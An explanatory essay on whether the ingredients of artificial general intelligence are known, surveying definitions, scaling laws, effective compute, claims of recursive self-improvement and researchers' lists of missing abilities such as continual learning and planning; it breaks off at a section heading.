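# Are the ingredients of artificial general intelligence known?

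## What it would mean to know the ingredients of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about exactly where that threshold lies, what such a system would consist of, and whether anyone can already name the mechanisms, data and resources it would need.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the first list of candidate ingredients, at the start of the field. It proposed that ten people spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The plan rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This conjecture implies that the ingredients of intelligence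 can be described, but it doesn't identify them.

The four authors then listed seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, "neuron nets", the theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness as a source of creativity. They acknowledged that some of these were poorly developed. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. They reported partial results on neuron nets, the ancestors of today's neural networks, and asked for more theory. Creative thinking, they suggested, differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by some randomness guided by intuition, but this appeal to intuition leaves most of creativity unexplained.

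In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues thought the major obstacle to their work was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, though they accepted that those computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Their aims included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a carefully selected group to make a significant advance on at least one of these aims in one summer.

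### Definitions that give different answers

The term AGI caught on decades later. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), traces it to a small community of researchers who kept pursuing thinking machines through the 1990s, when the field's reputation was low. Companies have since taken over the term, and its meaning has shifted. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find no agreed definition. They note that the companies' definitions mostly compare machines with "humans" but leave unclear whether that means the best human at each task, an average one or one picked at random.

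OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about paid work, much of which is done away from a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a new model from the company Anthropic, uses a narrower test: whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. The reviewer judges that the model "almost" passes, but concedes that the test leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A system could therefore pass it and still fall short of the charter's definition. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI, but engineers can't work out what to build from a profit threshold.

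Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar in an interview published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of the most creative people who ever lived. It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, rather than just solve a hard problem, and found a new artistic style, as Picasso did, rather than imitate known ones. Hassabis also included physical skill. In January 2026 he judged existing systems to be nowhere near this. He has since proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity unaided (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). By October 2026 he expected AGI, defined the same way, within two to three years.

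A third definition, which goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, concerns how a system acquires its skills. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his objection to ordinary tests, developers can get a high score with enough data or enough tuning to one task, and the score is then a poor guide to how the system would cope with something new. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, applies this idea by defining AGI as a system that can learn whatever skills people can learn, just as efficiently. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it ran with OpenAI's own memory features.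 ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

It still declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and fixed goals. The number of actions also measures only experience inside the game and leaves out everything that went into the model beforehand. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed, counts that too. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn much better.

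Others think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who made the case with Peter Norvig in 2023, treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He told Musser that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because there was no fixed limit to what a user could ask of them. The same systems are therefore already AGI, almost AGI or not close to it, depending on the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI's president nor Nvidia's chief executive specified a definition or a test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

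The ingredients of AGI depend on how it is defined. A company that wants AGI to do most paid work could combine many specialised components, without needing a machine that can devise a new theory of physics. Hassabis's AGI needs whatever abilities let Einstein develop relativity, and Chollet's needs a way to learn from very little data. Two researchers who seem to disagree about whether the ingredients are known may be defining AGI differently.

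### Abilities, mechanisms and sufficiency

"Knowing the ingredients" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing which abilities are needed. Anyone who has watched birds can work out that a plane must lift, steer and land, but people knew this for centuries without being able to build a wing. It can also mean knowing a mechanism that produces an ability, such as a surface shaped to generate lift when air flows over it. Or it can mean knowing that the parts suffice, so that the whole will fly with the parts in those proportions and nothing left out. A person could have a good wing, engine and rudder without knowing this, since the engine might weigh more than the wing can carry.

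The Dartmouth headings mix the first two kinds of knowledge. Language, abstraction and self-improvement are abilities, while neuron nets and guided randomness are proposed mechanisms. The proposal does not address whether these ingredients would be sufficient.

Researchers can name an ability that AGI needs and have a candidate mechanism for it without knowing whether the mechanism is enough. Continual learning, which means learning lastingly from new experience after deployment without losing what was learned before, is an example. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI will need it, and few people would object to including it in a list of abilities. He also had a candidate mechanism that had worked on a small scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs taught themselves board games from scratch, and a related program kept learning on top of what it already knew. But games are far easier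 than the world outside them, and Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether such techniques would carry over, or how to combine them with large models.

A list of abilities describes what an AGI must do, but not how to build one. Knowing that it needs "long-term planning" helps an engineer about as much as knowing that an aircraft needs lift. The four components of intelligence that ARC Prize sets out to test with its games (exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution) are useful for deciding what to measure, but they don't specify what to build.

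Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to establish in advance. Building the machine and watching it work would settle the matter only if people agreed on what counts as working. Establishing sufficiency beforehand requires a theory good enough to calculate the result. In one formal theory, proposed in 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence mathematically as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Fletcher and Khan note, though, that this account leaves out the resource constraints that any real system faces.

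Whether the ingredients are sufficient also depends on their quantities. Researchers could have every mechanism right and lack only enough computation or data, in which case they would only need to scale up the system. Or they could have plenty of both but be missing a mechanism. These situations can look alike from the outside because in both cases the system does not yet have general intelligence.

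### How developers build a frontier system in 2026

Much of the argument is about whether one kind of machine already contains the ingredients. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider the architecture of a possible human-level AGI "more concrete than ever (but not certain)" because of recent advances in frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

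Developers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, they feed it text, have it compute a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Repeating this across an enormous quantity of text produces a large language model (LLM). As Musser explains, predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Some developers add other material; Google designed its Gemini models from the beginning to handle images and video too.

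After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably carry out tasks, so developers train it further. An important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This is simplest where a computer can check the outcome, as with a numerical answer or code that must pass a test. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the data systems generate by acting in simulation and in the real world may also make up for a shortage of good text.

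The next ingredient is reasoning at run time, in which the model generates a long stretch of intermediate working before it answers. Users can pay for more or less of it. In ARC Prize's most basic setup for its games, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting for reasoning effort, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at the maximum. But it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice the "low" figure. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the gains typically level off as thinking time grows.

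Developers also give the model tools, such as web search or a place to run code, which can compensate for its weaknesses. In one of ARC Prize's trials, Astra could write and run programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a path-finding program, then separate programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

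The last layer is the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls during a task. It can have a large effect on performance. The 62.7% came from a harness that carried forward only the notes that the model had written. When ARC Prize used a harness that kept the model's internal reasoning between calls and condensed long histories, the same model scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting, without any retraining. A list of ingredients that covered only the neural network would miss whatever made that difference.

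Developers freeze a model's parameters after training. The system can still look things up and keep notes, but doing so doesn't change the underlying model. *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis, speaking at a summit in New Delhi, named this lack of continual learning as one of the gaps between present systems and AGI. He also named weak long-range planning and "jagged" performance, in which a model can win a gold medal in mathematics and then get an elementary question wrong.

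The Dartmouth group hoped to describe each feature of intelligence precisely and then program it. Developers today instead describe a training procedure, which produces abilities that nobody has described precisely enough to program. The dispute is partly about whether describing the procedure counts as knowing the ingredients.

### Four positions

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was sure large models would be a key component of AGI, and that his only question was whether other components would be needed too. Researchers in the wider field disagree more, and most of their views fall near one of four positions.

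- The ingredients are known: the mechanisms now in use, with more computation, more data and good engineering, will suffice.
- A few nameable pieces are missing: present systems supply most of what AGI needs, but abilities such as continual learning or long-term planning await one or two real breakthroughs, which is the view Hassabis leans towards.
- A different architecture is needed: large language models are the wrong foundation, as Yann LeCun, the deep-learning researcher whom Hassabis names as his opponent on this point, maintains.
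- Nobody yet knows what general intelligence is made of: without a theory of what to build, even a full list of abilities would not tell researchers which mechanisms to look for or when they had found enough of them.

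## The view that the ingredients are known and the rest is scale and engineering

People who hold this view don't usually claim to understand intelligence, only to have a procedure that will produce it.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named this idea "prosaic AGI", meaning a system that would replicate human behaviour without its builders having discovered anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%, so he was claiming only that the ingredients might be known. Part of his evidence was that, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He also observed that a programmer could already write code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment.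 Christiano expected such a system to come from reinforcement learning, as he was writing before the text predictors that are now central to the argument.

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and was still trained to predict the next word. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had designed into it. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern treated this as one case of a general pattern, the "blessings of scale", in which faults of small neural networks disappear when developers make the networks larger and train them on more data, even where researchers had expected to need a complicated new design. Gwern's examples from outside text included a set of video-game experiments. Agents that trained on hundreds of levels learned those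 levels individually and got worse at others, while agents that trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

The scaling hypothesis is that this pattern continues all the way to AGI. On this account, intelligence consists of simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience, on a scale that was still out of reach in 2020. Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" supports this view, arguing that general methods that use more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge.

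Gwern also offered a conjecture about why prediction might produce abilities, a question that researchers were still debating. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent the rules of addition, so at first memorising is the easier way to reduce its errors. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, doing the arithmetic becomes the most compact way to predict the answers, and training then favours whatever part of the network does it.

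### What a scaling law predicts

The hypothesis drew much of its credibility from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation. Gwern had expected the gains from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its error still followed the predicted curve. In a follow-up two years later, Gwern reported that the curves had still not bent.

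The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens (words or word fragments), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by the finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow, respectively.

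The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16, for a total of about 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, took roughly the same amount of computation to train, but it had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of about 1.99. The formula therefore predicts that the smaller model with more data will do better, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests. Such predictions make the rest of the work look like engineering, because a developer can decide how to divide computation between model size and data before training begins.

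The constants turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published charts and found that the formula fitted them poorly and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow. Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the unrounded constants, the loss for Chinchilla is about 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but the part that further scaling could remove falls by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. Two fits can therefore give similar losses for models of the size already built but different estimates of how much more scaling could reduce the loss.

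Even a perfect fit would not show what a larger model can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data, which takes about a hundred times the computation. With the original constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Whether the larger model can prove a theorem or run a project for a week cannot be inferred from either number. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text consists of proofs. A small drop could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from the mastery of one rare skill.

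Gwern saw this difficulty and asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge when, but didn't answer. Gwern also pointed out that GPT-3's scores on standard language tests gave little warning of how flexibly the model could write. Genewein and colleagues accept that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes break down. The Chinchilla formula also covers only pretraining on existing text, not the effects of later reinforcement learning or of giving the model tools.

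*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. It counts the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs to forecasting that carry a genuine signal. It also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Scaling laws describe a regular fall in the loss, and the claim that this fall will bring every ability AGI needs is an extrapolation from the abilities that have appeared so far.

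### Effective compute and "unhobbling"

Developers have improved their models both by buying more chips and by finding more efficient algorithms. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical computation by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a better training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples, just as it would if the developer had tripled the number of chips.

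Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Computation per dollar has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last ten years. To estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency, they use the computation needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. That amount has fallen about threefold a year since then. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continues to the end of the decade, developers will then have about a thousand times today's effective compute.

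The group stresses that the uncertainty in each factor of its estimate compounds, so the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. One study it cites puts algorithmic gains for modern models at sixfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the yearly growth, and after five years the two estimates would differ by a factor of 32. The group also accepts that the current approach may reach natural limits by about 2030.

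Their account of the efficiency gains fits the engineering view well. Most of the gains came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. But researchers measure these gains by how much compute it takes to match a level of performance that some system has already reached, so the gains don't by themselves amount to new abilities. Tenfold growth in effective compute also doesn't imply tenfold growth in anything else. If each further step in ability takes several times as much effective compute as the one before, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress.

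Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this kind of arithmetic to make the most detailed version of the case in June 2024, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that effective compute grew by a factor of between about 30,000 and a million from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. Over the same period, by a comparison he admitted was imperfect, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by a further factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027, producing another jump in ability of the same size. This would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher. He defined AGI as a system that could fully automate such a job, and allowed that robotics might take longer.

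He also thought that models already had abilities they couldn't use, because developers had left them "hobbled" in obvious ways. Models had been made to answer hard mathematics problems with the first thing that came to mind, which a person would do badly too. Letting them write out their working was one form of what he called unhobbling. Other forms were training them on human feedback, giving them tools and improving the software around them. He cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of a set of tasks at first, 20% after the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and surrounding software.

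Aschenbrenner named three "key ingredients" for turning a chatbot into something like a remote colleague:

- Onboarding: giving the model the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, perhaps by putting a company's documents into a very long prompt.
- Longer thinking: GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months.
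- Computer use: letting the model work with ordinary software, join calls and send messages, as an employee would.

Aschenbrenner's forecast about thinking has held up well. He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and correct mistakes. Half a year later, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI was promoting a series of reasoning models and testing a new one, o3. Reasoning at run time is now standard in frontier systems. Onboarding is less settled. A long prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it doesn't supply the continual learning that Hassabis thinks AGI will need. Aschenbrenner classed this gap as a fault that engineering could fix, but Hassabis thinks closing it may take a breakthrough.

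The argument also contains an unsolved research problem, which Aschenbrenner called the data wall. Meta's Llama 3 model had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held only about 30 trillion after a basic removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but after about sixteen passes it adds almost nothing. Aschenbrenner conceded that the approach would stop working without something new. His model for a solution was AlphaGo, which first imitated human experts at the board game Go and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He wrote that finding an equivalent of self-play for language models was a key research problem. In 2024, nobody had published a working method. He thought the companies would probably solve the problem, since deep learning had overcome every supposed wall for a decade, but he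 also saw a real chance that progress would stall.

### Altman's claim to know how

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a blog post that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January 2025, writing that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year.

Altman didn't describe the method, so outsiders could not judge whether it had gaps. The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" also leaves unclear what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work, whereas VentureBeat quotes another company definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* also quotes an earlier passage of the post, in which he wrote that there was still much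 to understand and much that the company did not know. That passage doesn't contradict his claim, since a person can be confident of a method without knowing why it works, but it does make the claim weaker than it sounds on its own.

TIME reported the post alongside the views of two doubters. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said when asked about building AGI on existing hardware that the uncertainty was so great that categorical declarations seemed ungrounded. Fortune reported that Altman asked his followers to lower their expectations two weeks after the post, as rumours circulated that OpenAI had already achieved AGI.

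### The trend lines in 2026

Since then, the measured trends have mostly matched the expectations of people who thought progress would continue. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. However, the size of a point is arbitrary, and no score on the scale is defined as AGI.

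METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It is the task length at which a model succeeds on half of attempts, estimated from a set of mostly software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time is 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months.

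In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimated time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. In the spring it measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. The horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept.

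Neither trend shows whether the ingredients were already known when it began. The faster growth Epoch reports roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers had to invent. If researchers supply a useful new idea every year or two, the trend line stays straight, and someone who looks only at the line could credit all the progress to scale. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this, since he expected a steady supply of new algorithms and told readers to trust the trend even though individual discoveries look random. But his forecast then assumes that discoveries will continue, which is a weaker claim than that the ingredients are already known.

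### What counts as a "current approach"

Many researchers doubt that current methods are enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed the research community for its March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and just over half from North America. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

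This is good evidence that only a minority of those researchers held the engineering view. It is weaker evidence about the industry, which produces most of the largest models but employed fewer of the respondents. The respondents also answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

The result also depends on how each person read the question. "Scaling" can mean training a larger version of the same network on more text, which hardly any developer now considers a complete plan. "Current approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time, tools and the software around the model. Someone who thinks AGI needs all of these might call scaling insufficient and still agree with Aschenbrenner about what to build.

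Accounts of the survey are even less precise than its wording. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, reports that most of the researchers think deep learning alone is not enough for AGI. This is a stronger claim than the one in the survey question, because a new method of training neural networks would fall outside current approaches but still be deep learning.

Francesca Rossi, a past president of AAAI who works at IBM, gave Brodsky an example of what she would add. A language model might propose an answer, and a separate component that follows explicit logical rules might check whether it makes sense. Developers do something similar when they let a model write and run a program to test its predictions, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Rossi presents the combination as an alternative to relying on scale, while Aschenbrenner would class it as tools and unhobbling. Some of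 the disagreement in the survey is therefore about what to call a system that both sides might build. The rest is a substantive disagreement about whether a network trained on data can form a sound model of cause and effect at all.

### If AI systems could find what is missing

In a newer form of the argument, people don't need to know all the ingredients, because AI systems will soon be good enough at research to find whatever is missing. Aschenbrenner already relied on this idea in 2024. He wrote that once models could automate AI research, the automated engineers would solve the remaining bottlenecks themselves, and millions of them might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. On this view, people already know a path to AGI, which is to build an automated researcher with today's methods and have it look for the remaining ingredients.

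The mechanism is a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems speed up AI research, which produces systems that are faster, cheaper to run in large numbers and perhaps more capable, and these speed up the research further. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, in which progress multiplies by the same factor each year, from hyperbolic growth, in which the rate itself rises as the systems improve and the curve would mathematically reach infinity at a finite date. They regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, because in real systems frictions usually flatten such a curve into an S-shape long before that date. Nobody yet knows at what point those frictions would begin to slow AI research.

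Three companies have reported progress towards such a loop. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that a person had needed to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

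Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as its head in August, attributed the lab's faster progress to recursive self-improvement in an interview published on 30 November 2026. According to Mint's summary, this means AI systems that help develop later ones, and Kavukcuoglu considers human oversight essential. Mint gives no measurement of the effect.

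These are all companies' reports about themselves, and each company benefits commercially if people believe its models are improving quickly. Sarma and colleagues accept that the labs are best placed to track how much of their own research they have automated, and recommend standardised measures so that others can compare the results. They suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is below that threshold, though the two measures may not be the same.

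The share of the work that Claude does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude's 26% used to take 26% of a project's time, the steps had to be done in order, and Claude did its part instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the pace this way, automation would have to remove half of the time. Real research could speed up more than this because automated workers can also run more experiments in parallel, but those experiments compete for the same chips. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress.

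Speeding up research is also different from finding a missing ingredient. Automated systems have an advantage when the problem is already defined and a quick test can show whether a change helped, as with the many small efficiency gains that make up most algorithmic progress. If AGI needs a mechanism that nobody has thought of, there may be no such test, and a promising idea might show its value only in a very large and expensive training run. OpenAI's automated research intern works on problems that people have already defined. The company's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

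## The view that a few nameable pieces are missing

Some researchers think that only a few problems separate current systems from AGI, and that they can already define those problems. They expect large neural networks to supply most of what AGI needs, and they can name the abilities those networks lack.

Hassabis is the best known of them, and he has given several lists of what is missing. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning (dividing a distant goal into stages and each stage into steps), long-term memory and consistency. He also thought that systems were far from being able to invent their own scientific hypotheses. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Kantrowitz that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, better long-term reasoning and planning, and a more efficient context window,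 which is the text a model can take into account at once. He wants systems to store only what is important, as he thinks the brain does. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis named another missing ability that week, learning from just a few examples.

In New Delhi that February, Hassabis emphasised consistency. According to Sharma, he argued that human experts don't usually fail at easy versions of problems in their own field, and that a general intelligence shouldn't either. He also asked for creativity, which Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) explains as the ability to come up with the right questions and hypotheses as well as solve a conjecture. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises his April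 2026 list as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

Each list has more items than the one or two breakthroughs Hassabis expects. The lists are consistent with his estimate only if one breakthrough would fill several gaps, or if ordinary engineering would fill most of them. He allows for the engineering route, since he told Kantrowitz that existing techniques still had plenty of room for improvement and that it was unclear whether scaling them up would be enough. When pressed, though, he sided with those who expect new ideas to be necessary.

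Two other researchers took similar positions in late 2025, both in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October that AI agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and sound poorly, couldn't use computers well and lacked continual learning. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and expected solving them to take about a decade.

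Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a single deeper gap in November. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and later has the better career. Sutskever thinks progress again depends on research ideas more than on scale. He implied that he had ideas about the missing mechanism but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether he knows what it is.

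### What DeepMind's researchers call insufficient

Genewein and colleagues specify more exactly what falls short. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is insufficient to reach human-level AGI, even when developers add reasoning at run time, document retrieval and tools to the trained model. Their claim covers most of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, as well as larger pretraining runs. They cite no survey for the consensus, although the 2025 AAAI survey offers some support for it.

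They then name some of the missing ingredients: nearly unlimited context or some form of working memory, continual learning, and training that teaches agents to make robust decisions in interactive environments. They expect AGI to need some of these. They call them "evolutions" of the current paradigm because large research communities already work on them with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict.

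The boundary between evolutions and paradigm shifts is blurry. A world model predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions will cause. The group discusses learned world models among the evolutions but mentions explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift.

### Older lists and newer ones

Researchers were making such lists before today's large language models existed. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) listed "core ingredients" of human intelligence that most learning systems of the time lacked. They argued that people start with an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, learn by building causal models out of reusable parts, use what they learned on earlier tasks to learn new ones faster, and combine quick, habitual responses with slower planning. In one of the paper's examples,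 DeepMind's game-playing network practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still played far worse than people who had practised for two. Lake and colleagues did not regard their list as complete.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a shorter list of breakthroughs still to come: language and common sense, the cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the discovery of useful high-level actions, and the management of mental activity. High-level actions would let a system plan a trip abroad without planning every movement of its limbs. Managing mental activity means deciding which lines of thought are worth pursuing.

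The table groups related items in the same row, although their authors sometimes meant slightly different things.

| Item | Lake and colleagues, 2017 | Russell, 2019 | Hassabis, January 2025 | Hassabis, January to April 2026 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Common sense only, as intuitive physics and psychology | Yes | – | – | – |
| A model of how the world works | Intuitive physics, causal models | – | – | World models | World models |
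| Learning from few examples | Reusable parts, learning to learn | – | – | Yes | – |
| Lasting, cumulative learning | – | Concepts and theories | – | Continual learning | Continual learning |
| Memory and context | – | – | Long-term memory | Better memory, efficient context | Near-unlimited context, working memory |
| Planning | Planning with a model | High-level actions | Hierarchical planning | Long-term planning | Planning over long horizons |
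| Choosing what to think about, reasoning | Fast approximate inference | Managing mental activity | Reasoning | Reasoning | – |
| Consistency | – | – | Yes | Yes | Robust decisions by agents |
| Invention | – | – | New hypotheses | Creativity | – |

Planning is the only item on all five lists. Lasting learning has been on most of them since 2019, and Hassabis moved it to the front in 2026. Language and the understanding of other minds are no longer listed. Memory and consistency are new, at least as separate items. Faults in both became obvious once people could talk to a system for hours and watch it solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one.

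Some items may have changed their names instead of disappearing. Lake and colleagues wanted intuitive physics, and Hassabis now wants world models, which he told Kantrowitz are essential for planning far ahead in the real world. He sees Google's video generator Veo as a step in that direction, because producing a plausible scene requires some grasp of how liquids and objects behave. (LeCun wants world models too, but as the basis of a different architecture.)

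### Why new training erases old knowledge

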